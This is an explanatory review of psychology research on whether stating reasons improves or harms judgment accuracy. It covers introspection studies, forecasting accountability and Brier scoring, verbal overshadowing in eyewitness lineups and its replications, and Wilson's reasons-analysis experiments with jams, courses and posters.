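# Does having to state reasons make judgments more or less accurate?

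## What counts as stating reasons, and how accuracy is measured

Judges, doctors, teachers and intelligence analysts often have to explain a judgment before anyone will act on it. In the 1970s psychologists began to ask whether people can explain their judgments correctly, and since about 1990 they have run many experiments on whether explaining a judgment makes it better or worse. Explaining lowered accuracy in some experiments, raised it in others and made no difference in several. The findings conflict partly because researchers have used "giving reasons" for quite different activities and have measured accuracy in ways that do not always give the same result.

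### Five requests for reasons

Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 20% chance of losing office before the end of the year, and a colleague asks her why. The colleague could be asking for any of the following.

- A description of something she perceived. She watched the president's last televised speech, and the colleague wants to know what the aide standing behind him looked like. Her description comes after the speech but before any later judgment that draws on her memory of it, such as picking out the aide from a set of photographs. Psychologists use the term verbal overshadowing for worse recognition of something seen, caused by having described it in words.
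- A private analysis of her own feeling. She senses that the president is fairly safe, and before she settles on a number she writes down why she feels that way. Nobody else need read it. This instruction goes by the name of reasons analysis, and its best-known test had students analyse why they liked or disliked various jams before rating them.
- A list of reasons for and against. She sets out what points to the president's fall and what points to his survival. The subject is now the president and no longer her feelings, and the list makes her look at the side she does not favour. She can write it before she gives any answer, or after a first answer and before she says how sure she is.
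- A justification to an audience. Her editor will want to hear how she got to 20%. Accountability, in the usual definition, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to others. The expectation comes before the judgment, while the justification itself mostly comes after.
- A justification that earns a grade. The editor ignores whether the president falls and marks her only on how well she reasoned, which is process accountability. (Under outcome accountability the editor would look only at whether the forecast proved right.) Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had other forecasters rate people's rationales, the written reasons they gave alongside their forecasts, from one to five, with the probability itself hidden from the raters. The rationale accompanies the forecast, but its writer knows about the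 grading from the start.

Reasons that someone gives after a judgment can't have shaped it unless the person expected to be asked for them or revises the judgment afterward. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, therefore told participants that they would have to justify some of their estimates, but not which ones. The requests came at random, directly after 20 of the 250 estimates.

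### Why giving reasons might change a judgment

If the forecaster reached 20% by consciously weighing some considerations, writing them down should mainly give her a chance to check them. But the number may be a tacit judgment, one whose grounds she cannot fully put into words. She will probably still give reasons when the colleague asks, and if she then adjusts the number to fit them, the new number will have a different basis from the old one and could be more or less accurate. How often this happens depends on how well people know what their judgments are based on.

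Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments. When asked, people may consult a theory about what would plausibly cause such a response, and report that. Their reports are sometimes correct because the theory happens to be right, but Nisbett and Wilson denied that even these correct reports came from introspection.

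Their most famous demonstration took place in a shop, where 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked a pair more often the further to the right it lay. *Strangers to Ourselves* (Wilson, 2002) gives the shares from left to right as 12, 17, 31 and 40%. People explained their choice by the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

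In another of the studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to respond to cues such as "name a detergent". Across eight such cues, having learned the relevant pair doubled the rate of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well, yet they explained the answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In a third study, which is closer to forecasting, students guessed how people at their university would behave on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. That information strongly affected some of the guesses and did not affect others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree for all of them.

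The stocking study drew particular criticism. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an argument, first made by Smith and Miller in 1978, that the shoppers were probably not responding to position. Shoppers tend to inspect the items one at a time from left to right. If they follow the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one", then with identical stockings they end up choosing the right-hand pair. On this account, they were comparing quality, so they could fairly cite it as their reason and deny that position influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare this to a person who views four apartments on four days and takes the one she saw on Thursday; nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously swayed her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process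 of deciding, and that only the process is a fair target for introspection.

This objection seems right about the stockings, but it is weaker for the word pairs, where it is hard to find a conscious rule that the students could have been reporting. Wilson later gave up part of the claim, conceding in his 2002 book that when the conscious self produces a response, people do have privileged access to its causes, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases". He still held that many judgments come from processes outside awareness, and that people make up reasons for those judgments without noticing.

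The best recent evidence suggests that introspection is more accurate than either side might have guessed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that varied on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44. Observers who saw the same choices, and who earned money for accuracy, were clearly worse at estimating the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people explain their choices only by theories anyone could apply.

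Those figures may not carry over to the forecaster. The participants could see the nine attributes and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report (without them the correlations fall slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82). Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had did not predict it. Other work has found weaker agreement. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the typical correlation between stated and revealed weights at 0.40 to 0.70. Slovic and colleagues found only 0.34 among 13 professional stockbrokers in 1972.

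Some of that shortfall may come from how researchers ask. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients and, ten months later, tried to identify their own pattern of decisions among twelve bar charts. They picked the right chart within three guesses 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So the doctors knew something about their own judgment that asking them to explain it in words might well have missed.

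The usual argument for asking people to explain themselves does not depend on any of this. While writing out her reasons, the forecaster may notice that two newspaper reports she had counted separately rely on the same anonymous source. Or she may realise that she never looked for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that would show roughly how often such things happen. If only 2 of 40 presidents in comparable trouble fell within a year, she would need to justify an estimate of 20%. Chang and colleagues note that many scholars recommend holding people accountable for how they decide, because they expect this to produce more deliberate thought and more learning. They can be right even if Wilson's narrower claim is also true, since the same hour of writing might lead the forecaster both to catch a real mistake and to talk herself out of a good hunch.

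### Measuring accuracy

Whether people state their real reasons is a separate question from whether their judgment is correct. The forecaster could be wrong about why she said 20%, and 20% could still be an excellent forecast. Researchers use several measures of a judgment's accuracy, depending on the kind of answer people give.

The simplest measure of accuracy is the proportion of correct answers, which works when people choose among options and every question has a right answer. It has to be compared with the score expected from guessing, since 60% is poor on true-or-false questions but very good when there are ten options. When no fact settles the question, such as how good a jam is, researchers measure agreement with an outside standard, usually expert ratings. This measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts can be trusted. When the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure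 the distance from the true value. In experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, people estimated how toxic bugs in drawings were, and the error score was the root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error.

Recognition tests need more care, because a person can say "yes, I have seen that face" more or less readily without seeing any better. Discriminability is how well someone tells true cases from false ones, whatever their readiness to say yes. The response criterion is how much evidence they require before saying it. Imagine two groups that each look at 100 faces they have seen before and 100 they have not:

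| | "Yes" to seen faces | "Yes" to new faces | Proportion correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 40 | 70% |
| Group B | 60 | 20 | 70% |

The standard measure of discriminability, d′, converts the two rates of saying yes into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other: d′ = z(yes to seen) − z(yes to new). For group A that is 0.84 − (−0.25), and for group B it is 0.25 − (−0.84), so d′ is about 1.09 for both. The groups discriminate equally well, but group B is more cautious. An experimenter who tested only the faces people had seen would record 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and might conclude that something had damaged group B's memory.

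Two further measures apply to probabilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the forecaster says 20% on fifty occasions and ten of the events happen, she is well calibrated at 20%. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated, so the president's fall would not prove her wrong. Someone who knows that a fifth of all such events happen can say 20% every time and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which events are more likely. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Either measure can improve while overall accuracy stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues cite two experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which process accountability did not change accuracy but improved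 calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other.

The Brier score puts everything into one number. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the probability the forecaster gave it and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. With two outcomes the score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then happens has implicitly given 25% to its not happening, and scores

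(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

Had the event not happened, the score would have been 1.125. Saying 50% always earns 0.5. (Some authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 20% expects a score of 0.32 if she reports 20%, and a worse score of 0.365 if she reports 5% to sound decisive.

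### Three things a request for reasons can change

A request for reasons can change the judgment, the confidence that the person attaches to it, and what other people learn.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence separately. Having to justify estimates of toxicity made them neither more nor less accurate. But participants also said, after each estimate, how far off they thought they were, and when they had just justified an estimate, they thought they were further off than usual, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. People who only had to break their estimate down into the contribution of each feature did not lose confidence in this way. Judgment and confidence are harder to separate in a probability forecast, because 20% is both a judgment about the president and a statement of how sure the forecaster is that he will survive. If writing out her reasons moves her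 to 30%, we can't tell from the number alone whether she has learned something about the president or only become less sure of herself.

Stating reasons can affect other people's forecasts even when the writer's own forecast doesn't change. A rationale may contain a legible argument, one whose steps others can inspect and dispute, and readers may find a fact or comparison class in it that they had missed. Chang and colleagues measured this by tracking how readers changed their forecasts. In their example, a reader moves from 30% to 20% on an event that does not happen, and the writer of the rationale gets the credit. The reader's Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.08, while the writer's doesn't change. A rationale can be just as persuasive in the wrong direction. If the event had happened, the same rationale would have worsened the reader's score from 0.98 to 1.28.

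## Describing a face and then failing to recognise it

Police usually ask a witness to describe the culprit before they show her a lineup. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, reported that describing a face made people worse at recognising it later, even though recalling something generally makes it easier to remember. Their experiments prompted most of the later research on whether putting something into words can make a judgment worse.

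### The robbery video

In the first experiment, participants watched a 44-second video of an unmasked man robbing a bank. After a 20-minute unrelated filler task, half of them spent five minutes writing a detailed description of the robber's face, while the other half (the controls) did another unrelated task. Immediately afterwards, everyone saw eight photographs, one of the robber and seven of men who resembled him, and either picked one or said that the robber was not there. Of the controls, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. In another experiment from the same series, people wrote the description straight after the video and waited ten minutes before the lineup. The gap was nearly as large, with 71% of the controls picking the robber compared with 49% of those who had described him.

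Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating this. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found that describing a face slightly lowered accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.12. If about half of all participants pick the right face, that correlation means describing the face lowers accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, half the drop in the first experiment. Accuracy was more likely to fall when the lineup immediately followed the description, and when the experimenters pressed people for an elaborate description instead of letting them write what came to mind.

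Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a much larger test in which many laboratories used the original video and followed a single protocol fixed in advance. In 31 laboratories, participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later. On average, 51% of the describers picked him, against 55% of controls, a drop of 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In 10 of the 31 laboratories, the describers did better than the controls. In a second round, at 22 laboratories, participants waited 20 minutes after the video before describing the robber, then saw the lineup right away. On average, 38% of the describers picked him, against 54% of controls, a drop of 16 points (12.1 to 20.5).

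The second round was added because the protocol mistakenly put the description in a different place from Schooler's first experiment. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, explains that he checked the protocol beforehand but missed the difference. He learned of it in November 2013, and the organisers agreed to run the original order as well before they analysed any results.

Schooler takes the outcome as proof that the effect is real, against a critic who had suggested that it might come from journals publishing only successful experiments. That seems right for the delayed description. He concedes that the effect shrank, from 22 points to 4 with an early description and from 25 to 16 with a delayed one. He writes that his 25 points still fell within the replication's confidence interval, but the interval stops at 20.5. Small early experiments tend to get published when chance has inflated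 their results, and Schooler accepts that this could account for the shrinkage. He adds, "albeit reluctantly", that he still suspects something else is involved and wonders about mechanisms that science has not yet recognised, but the small samples seem enough to explain the shrinkage.

A more important difference was in the mistakes people made. In the original experiments, describing the robber made people more likely both to pick the wrong man and to say the robber was not in the lineup. In the replication, it only made them more likely to say he was not there.

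### Weaker memory or more caution

The lineups in the 1990 experiments and the replication were a poor test of memory because they all contained the robber, so anyone who declined to pick a face was wrong. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, point out that describing the robber could have made people worse at telling him from other faces (lower discriminability) or more cautious about picking anyone (a higher response criterion). To find out which, researchers also need lineups without the robber, where declining to pick is the right answer.

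In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky ran lineups with and without the culprit, and Mickes and Wixted report the results. When the culprit was present, 80% of controls picked him, compared with 63% of those who had described him first, which looks like the familiar harm from describing a face. When he was absent, 52% of describers correctly picked nobody, compared with 23% of controls. If half of all lineups contain the culprit, describers were right 57.5% of the time and controls 51.5%.

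A witness's caution also affects how far a court should trust an identification. In these data, controls had about a 13% chance of picking any particular innocent man, and describers about 8%. If the culprit were in half of the lineups, a suspect picked by a control would be guilty about 86% of the time, and one picked by a describer about 89%. Alogna and colleagues had suggested that courts should give less weight to witnesses who have described the culprit, if describing him substantially impairs recognition. Mickes and Wixted replied that such witnesses might deserve more weight, even if their memory is worse, as long as they have become cautious enough. They said psychologists should not advise courts on the question until someone had tested witnesses with lineups that leave out the culprit.

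Brent Wilson (not the Timothy Wilson who wrote with Nisbett), Seale-Carlisle and Mickes then did so in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (2018). They used the robbery video again in four online experiments, each with 717 to 1,197 people. Two experiments used six-person lineups and two used a single photograph, which police call a showup. In each pair, the description came straight after the video in one experiment and 20 minutes later, just before the test, in the other. About half the participants in each experiment saw photographs that did not include the robber.

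The researchers also asked people how confident they were and plotted correct against false identifications at each level of confidence. A larger area under the resulting curve means better discriminability, however cautious people are. (For lineups they measured only part of the curve, so the areas are comparable within a row of this table but not between lineups and single photographs.)

| Test, and when people described the robber | Picked the robber when present (controls / describers) | Picked an innocent suspect when absent (controls / describers) | Area under the curve (controls / describers) |
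|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup, at once | 49% / 52% | 11% / 9% | 0.153 / 0.183, not significant |
| Lineup, after 20 minutes | 62% / 38% | 9% / 7% | 0.155 / 0.096, p = 0.002 |
| Single photograph, at once | 65% / 57% | 29% / 18% | 0.735 / 0.756, not significant |
| Single photograph, after 20 minutes | 68% / 43% | 25% / 17% | 0.77 / 0.70, p = 0.018 |

Describers were more cautious in all four experiments, but their discriminability (d′) fell only when they wrote the description after a delay. This is easiest to see with the single photographs, where the two percentages in each condition give d′ directly. With an immediate description, d′ was about 0.94 for controls and 1.09 for describers, so describers made fewer correct identifications only because they were more cautious. With a delayed description, it was about 1.14 for controls and 0.78 for describers, and caution can't explain that difference.

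Even so, describers' high-confidence identifications were about as trustworthy as anyone else's. In the delayed lineup experiment, suspects picked with high confidence were guilty 91% of the time when the witness had given a description and 95% when the witness had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For single photographs the figure was 87% in both groups. The describers with weaker memories mostly knew it, and either expressed less confidence or picked nobody. Wilson and colleagues conclude that describers' reduced ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones should concern the police, who decide when to ask for a description, more than it should concern a jury faced with a confident witness.

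Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, repeated the delayed version with a new video of a middle-aged man stealing a handbag from a parked car. They recruited 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over, and journal reviewers approved the methods before any data were collected. As before, describing the thief made people less likely to pick him. Correct identifications fell from 60% to 44% in the younger group and from 37% to 20% in the older group. But false identifications also fell, and discriminability did not drop significantly in either group.

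The published counts also give accuracy across all lineups, half of which contained the thief. Young controls answered correctly 63.4% of the time and young describers 62.6%. For older people, the figures were 50.2% and 49.2%. Describing the thief therefore changed which mistakes people made but hardly changed how many they made. In the delayed single-photograph experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the same calculation, again treating the two kinds of test as equally common, shows a larger fall, from about 71% to 63%.

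It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Holdstock and colleagues measured slightly lower discriminability among describers in both age groups, so their results don't confirm a loss but could be consistent with a small one. The man in their video may also have been easier or harder to describe than the bank robber. It is now well established that people are more cautious after giving a description. A delayed description also seems likely to reduce discriminability for the robbery video, but we can't assume that it does so for faces in general.

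### How long people wait before describing

Wilson and colleagues ran the immediate and delayed versions as separate experiments, and the replication laboratories ran them as separate rounds. In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues instead randomly assigned people to different delays. In their first study, 4,501 American adults watched the robbery video online and solved Sudoku puzzles for 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. They then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals. Those who had waited less beforehand did more Sudoku afterwards, so that everyone reached the lineup the same length of time after the video.

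Describing the robber made no detectable difference to correct identifications after 5 or 10 minutes, but lowered them by about 7 points after 15 minutes and about 6 after 20. A second study, with 3,174 people, found drops of 3 points at 11 minutes, 5 at 12.5 minutes and 8 at 14 minutes, but only the last was statistically significant. Protzko and colleagues, who include Schooler, infer that the effect begins abruptly between 12 and 14 minutes, and speculate about an undiscovered form of medium-term memory.

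The data are too noisy to support that. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between 3 points at 11 minutes and 8 points at 14 could well be due to chance. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a straight line, but this was an exploratory test with only seven delays. A gradual increase over the first quarter of an hour remains quite possible. The effect also seems fragile. In pilot studies it appeared among people using desktop computers but not among those on phones or tablets, so the researchers restricted the main studies to desktops.

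All of these lineups contained the robber, so the studies can't measure discriminability properly. Protzko and colleagues tried to get around this by excluding everyone who said the robber was not there and calculating how often the rest picked the right man. Their counts for the 15- and 20-minute delays show how this works.

| | Picked the robber | Picked someone else | Said "not present" | Correct, out of everyone | Correct, out of those who picked a face |
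|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, controls | 166 | 262 | 125 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes, describers | 128 | 269 | 166 | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| 20 minutes, controls | 150 | 237 | 117 | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 20 minutes, describers | 132 | 207 | 214 | 23.9% | 38.9% |

At 20 minutes, describers were about 6 percentage points less accurate than controls. But among those who picked a face, 132 of 339 describers (38.9%) and 150 of 387 controls (38.8%) were right. By this calculation, the whole difference comes from describers picking nobody more often. At 15 minutes, describers who picked a face were right only 32.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for controls, which suggests they had also become worse at telling the robber from the others.

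Chance probably explains why describing a face seemed to damage memory after 15 minutes but only make people cautious after 20. Such a change within five minutes would be odd, and the effects on those who picked a face did not differ significantly between the two delays. Another 20-minute group, who spent only one minute on the description, had results more like those of the 15-minute group. Of those who picked a face, 33.6% were right, compared with 39.9% of the matching controls.

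The method probably also understates any harm to memory. When people become more cautious, those who stop picking a face should mostly be the least sure, and Wilson and colleagues found that unsure witnesses are wrong more often. If describing had only made people more cautious, those who still picked a face should therefore have been somewhat more accurate than controls. At 20 minutes, the share who picked a face fell from 77% to 61%, but the accuracy of those who picked did not rise. The two matching figures of 39% are therefore compatible with some loss of discriminability, which only lineups without the robber could have measured.

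### Explanations

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, compare three explanations of verbal overshadowing.

The oldest explanation is that the description interferes with recognition. A person who writes "thin face, dark eyes" now remembers both the face and her description, and may rely on the description when she sees the lineup. If it is inaccurate, it will mislead her. In one experiment that Chin and Schooler review, describing a face impaired recognition when people had to fill 25 lines even if they felt they were guessing. In another, an elaborate interview led witnesses to give more incorrect details, and those who gave more of them later did worse at recognition.

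But many studies have found no correlation between the quality of people's descriptions and their success in recognising the face. Inaccurate descriptions also can't explain why describing one face harms people's memory for another they didn't describe. Chin and Schooler cite several such results, including an experiment in which people saw a car and a face, and describing the car made them worse at recognising both.

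That result fits better with a shift in how people process faces. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but describing it forces them to go through it feature by feature. They may still be looking at noses and chins when the lineup appears, even if they described everything correctly. Macrae and Lewis found some support for this with the robbery video. They showed people large letters made up of small ones instead of asking them to describe the robber. Those who read out the small letters then recognised the robber less often than controls did, and those who read out the large letters recognised him more often. Researchers have also reported that the harm from a description fades if people wait, listen to music or solve a maze before the test, any of which might restore the usual way of looking. Yet Chin and Schooler acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to measure the supposed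 shift directly.

The timing results fit poorly with this account, which implies that the gap between description and lineup should matter most. The 2014 replication couldn't test this because, as Schooler noted, its two rounds changed both the delay before the description and the gap after it. In a comparison by Protzko and colleagues, people who described the robber at 15 minutes did Sudoku for five minutes before the lineup, while those who described him at 14 minutes went straight to it, yet the drop was about the same. This is weak evidence because five minutes may be too short for the shift to wear off, and the two groups also spent different amounts of time on the description.

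The simplest explanation is a shift in criterion. Clare and Lewandowsky suggested that people who try to describe a face discover how hard it is, lose confidence in their memory and become reluctant to pick anyone. This would resemble the result from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose participants became less confident after justifying an estimate but no less accurate. If this explanation is right, the effect should vanish when people have to pick someone, as it did in Clare and Lewandowsky's experiment. But other researchers, including Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in one of the 1990 experiments, found an effect even when "not present" wasn't an option. Caution therefore can't fully explain the effect unless those results were due to chance, which is possible given the small samples of the time.

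Wilson and colleagues propose a variant of the interference account that would explain why delay matters. A description may do harm by being vague, even if it is accurate. If a witness remembers mainly that the robber was white, male and dark-haired, and looks for those features, she will find them in every man in the lineup. Since people forget specific details fastest, descriptions should be vaguer the later they are given.

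To test this, they counted words that could help tell the robber from the other men, such as "chin", "cheek" and "wavy", and words that could not, such as "white" and "male". People who wrote after 20 minutes used fewer of the helpful words than people who wrote at once ("cheek" appeared 89 times, compared with 127) and about as many of the unhelpful ones. The difference was real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

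Wilson and colleagues then gave 128 students who had never seen the video one description each and asked them to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Of those who read an immediate description, 14% (roughly nine people) succeeded, compared with 3% (roughly two) of those who read a delayed one. The researchers take this as evidence that the early descriptions were more informative. But random guessing would have succeeded about 12.5% of the time, so even the early descriptions were nearly useless to a stranger. The late descriptions may have pointed readers towards the wrong man, which would fit the theory, but a result from so few people needs repeating. The experiment also doesn't show that witnesses rely on their own descriptions at the lineup. Those who write early may have stopped thinking about theirs 20 minutes later.

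Chin and Schooler expected different explanations to hold in different situations, and later evidence mostly supports this. Greater caution explains much of the drop in correct identifications, and perhaps all of it when people describe the face immediately after seeing it. When they describe it later, something else probably also contributes. Vague wording is a plausible candidate, but there is little evidence for it.

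### From faces to probabilities

Unlike someone matching a photograph to a remembered face, a forecaster who gives a president a 20% chance of losing office got much of her information in words and numbers, such as news reports, vote counts and the record of earlier presidents. Writing it down needn't replace a rich record with a poorer one. Verbal interference, or a shift towards separate features, is a more plausible worry where her forecast rests on something she can't easily describe, such as her sense from a television appearance that the president has lost his nerve. The face experiments give some reason to suspect that describing that impression could distort it, but no estimate of how often or how badly. None of the participants in those experiments had to explain why they picked a particular photograph.

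The dispute over lineups applies more directly to forecasting, because it concerns how to measure accuracy. Suppose researchers asked some forecasters to write out their reasons, then scored everyone only on coups that took place. If writing made people more reluctant to predict a coup, those who wrote out reasons would look worse, just as the describers did when every lineup contained the robber. The researchers would also have to score forecasts for cases where no coup took place.

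A cautious forecaster can't answer "not present", but she might move her probabilities closer to 50%. Whether that helps depends on how well calibrated she was before. Suppose she calls some events 80% likely. If 80% of them happen, lowering her forecasts to 70% worsens her expected Brier score from 0.32 to 0.34. If only 65% of them happen, the same change improves it from 0.50 to 0.46. Becoming less confident can therefore improve an overconfident forecaster's score even if she has learned nothing new about the events.

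## Explaining why you like something

Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author on the 1977 paper, ran many experiments on reasons analysis, in which people privately write down why they feel as they do before giving a judgment.

### Jams and courses

In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained experts had already ranked a much larger set, placing one of these jams first, one near the bottom and the others 11th, 24th and 32nd. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the controls wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. Everyone then rated the jams from one to nine. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who turned the experiment into a teaching protocol, describe the precautions. The experimenter threw the page of reasons in the bin, and a second experimenter, who didn't know which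 page each student had filled in, had them put their ratings in a covered box.

The controls' ratings correlated 0.55 on average with the experts' ranking. For students who had written reasons, the correlation was 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.

The experiment was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Someone who ranked five jams at random would reach a correlation of 0.5 or more with the experts' ranking over a fifth of the time, so each student's score is mostly noise and only the group averages are informative. With about 25 students in each group, a rough calculation gives a range of 0.1 to 0.7 for the true gap between the groups. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

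Newell and Shanks, in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to explain the tastes from memory. Writing may have interfered with those memories, much as describing a face after a delay seems to interfere with memory for the face. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are too few to settle the matter.

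It is also unclear why a student's taste in jam should match an expert's. The control group's correlation of 0.55 shows that untrained students and experts liked roughly the same jams, so writing reasons probably changed what the students responded to. But a student who now prefers a jam the experts dislike, and goes on enjoying it, is no worse off.

The second experiment had a better standard of accuracy. Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose among college courses for the following semester, and compared their choices with evaluations by students who had taken the courses. The evaluators at least knew what the courses were like, although they may have wanted different things from a course than the students choosing. One group analysed why they felt as they did about each course, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The first two groups'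 choices agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons made people focus on poor criteria, while rating every attribute made their judgments more moderate, so that they discriminated less between the courses. Suppose a student cares mainly about the teacher, and one course has a superb teacher (9 out of 10) while another has a poor one (3). Both courses score 5 on nine other attributes. If she judges by the teacher, the courses are six points apart. If she rates all ten attributes and counts them equally, the courses average 5.4 and 4.8, and a small preference for a later start could determine which course she prefers. Analysing reasons did not have this flattening effect, as people who did it spread their ratings about as widely as controls.

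No large, preregistered replication of either study seems to exist, which is odd because the jam experiment is famous and easy to run. The closest to a replication of the course study is *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999), which modified the procedure to examine how the effect arises. Students who reflected on their decision process took in the course descriptions less thoroughly than controls did, and generally distinguished less between important and unimportant information. This supports the claim that introspection can interfere with a decision. But the students also reported that they had not weighted the information as they should have, so they were at least partly aware of the problem.

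### Posters

To avoid relying on experts, Wilson and his co-authors next asked people how happy they were with their choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat clinging to a rope above the words "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the controls wrote about their studies and career plans. After the students rated the posters, the experimenter told them the study was over and they could take one home.

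The students chose their posters alone. The posters were rolled up in bins with only their blank backs showing, so the experimenter couldn't see which one a student took. At the end of the semester, an average of 25 days later, a caller who didn't know which group each student had been in asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, and whether they planned to keep it. The caller also asked how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for.

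| | Controls | Students who wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took a painting home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (average of all students = 0) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

All these differences between the groups were statistically significant, but this study was also small. If the students who wrote reasons had chosen as the controls did, about 21 of the 22 would have taken a painting, so the effect on choice amounts to a difference of seven people.

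### How reasons could mislead

Wilson's explanation for these results runs as a chain:

1. People do not know all the causes of their liking.
2. When they have to give reasons, they list ones that are easy to put into words and sound plausible.
3. Those reasons imply a somewhat different attitude from the one they started with.
4. They adopt the new attitude and choose by it.
5. Later, once they have stopped thinking about the reasons, the old attitude returns.

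For example, someone may like a Monet on sight but then find she can say only that some of the colours are dull and haystacks are boring.

This could reverse a choice. Suppose a student's liking for a poster normally depends 80% on its mood and 20% on its subject. The Monet scores 9 for mood and 3 for subject, which gives 7.8 overall, and the cat scores 4 and 8, which gives 4.8. Subject is easier to write about than mood, so writing might raise the weight on subject to 60% and lower the weight on mood to 40%. The Monet would then fall to 5.4 and the cat would rise to 6.4, so she would choose the cat even though she had noticed nothing false about either poster.

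**People may not know why they like something.** Besides the older experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, the most striking evidence comes from studies of "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Those who didn't notice explained why they preferred the one they had turned down. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared the wording of reasons for real and switched choices and found very few differences.

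This shows that people can readily give reasons for a choice they never made. It is weaker evidence that they didn't know why they made their original choice. A shopper who is tasting grapefruit jam, and believes she chose it, may simply be describing what she tastes.

Morris and colleagues found evidence that points the other way: people choosing homes and films accurately reported how they made their choices. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes and adds them together, but only 40% of the people in the newer experiments did so, and the others took shortcuts. Some of the older studies could therefore have marked accurate reports as wrong. However, the homes came with a list of attributes, whereas someone tasting jam has to work out what the attributes are and is more likely to miss the ones that matter.

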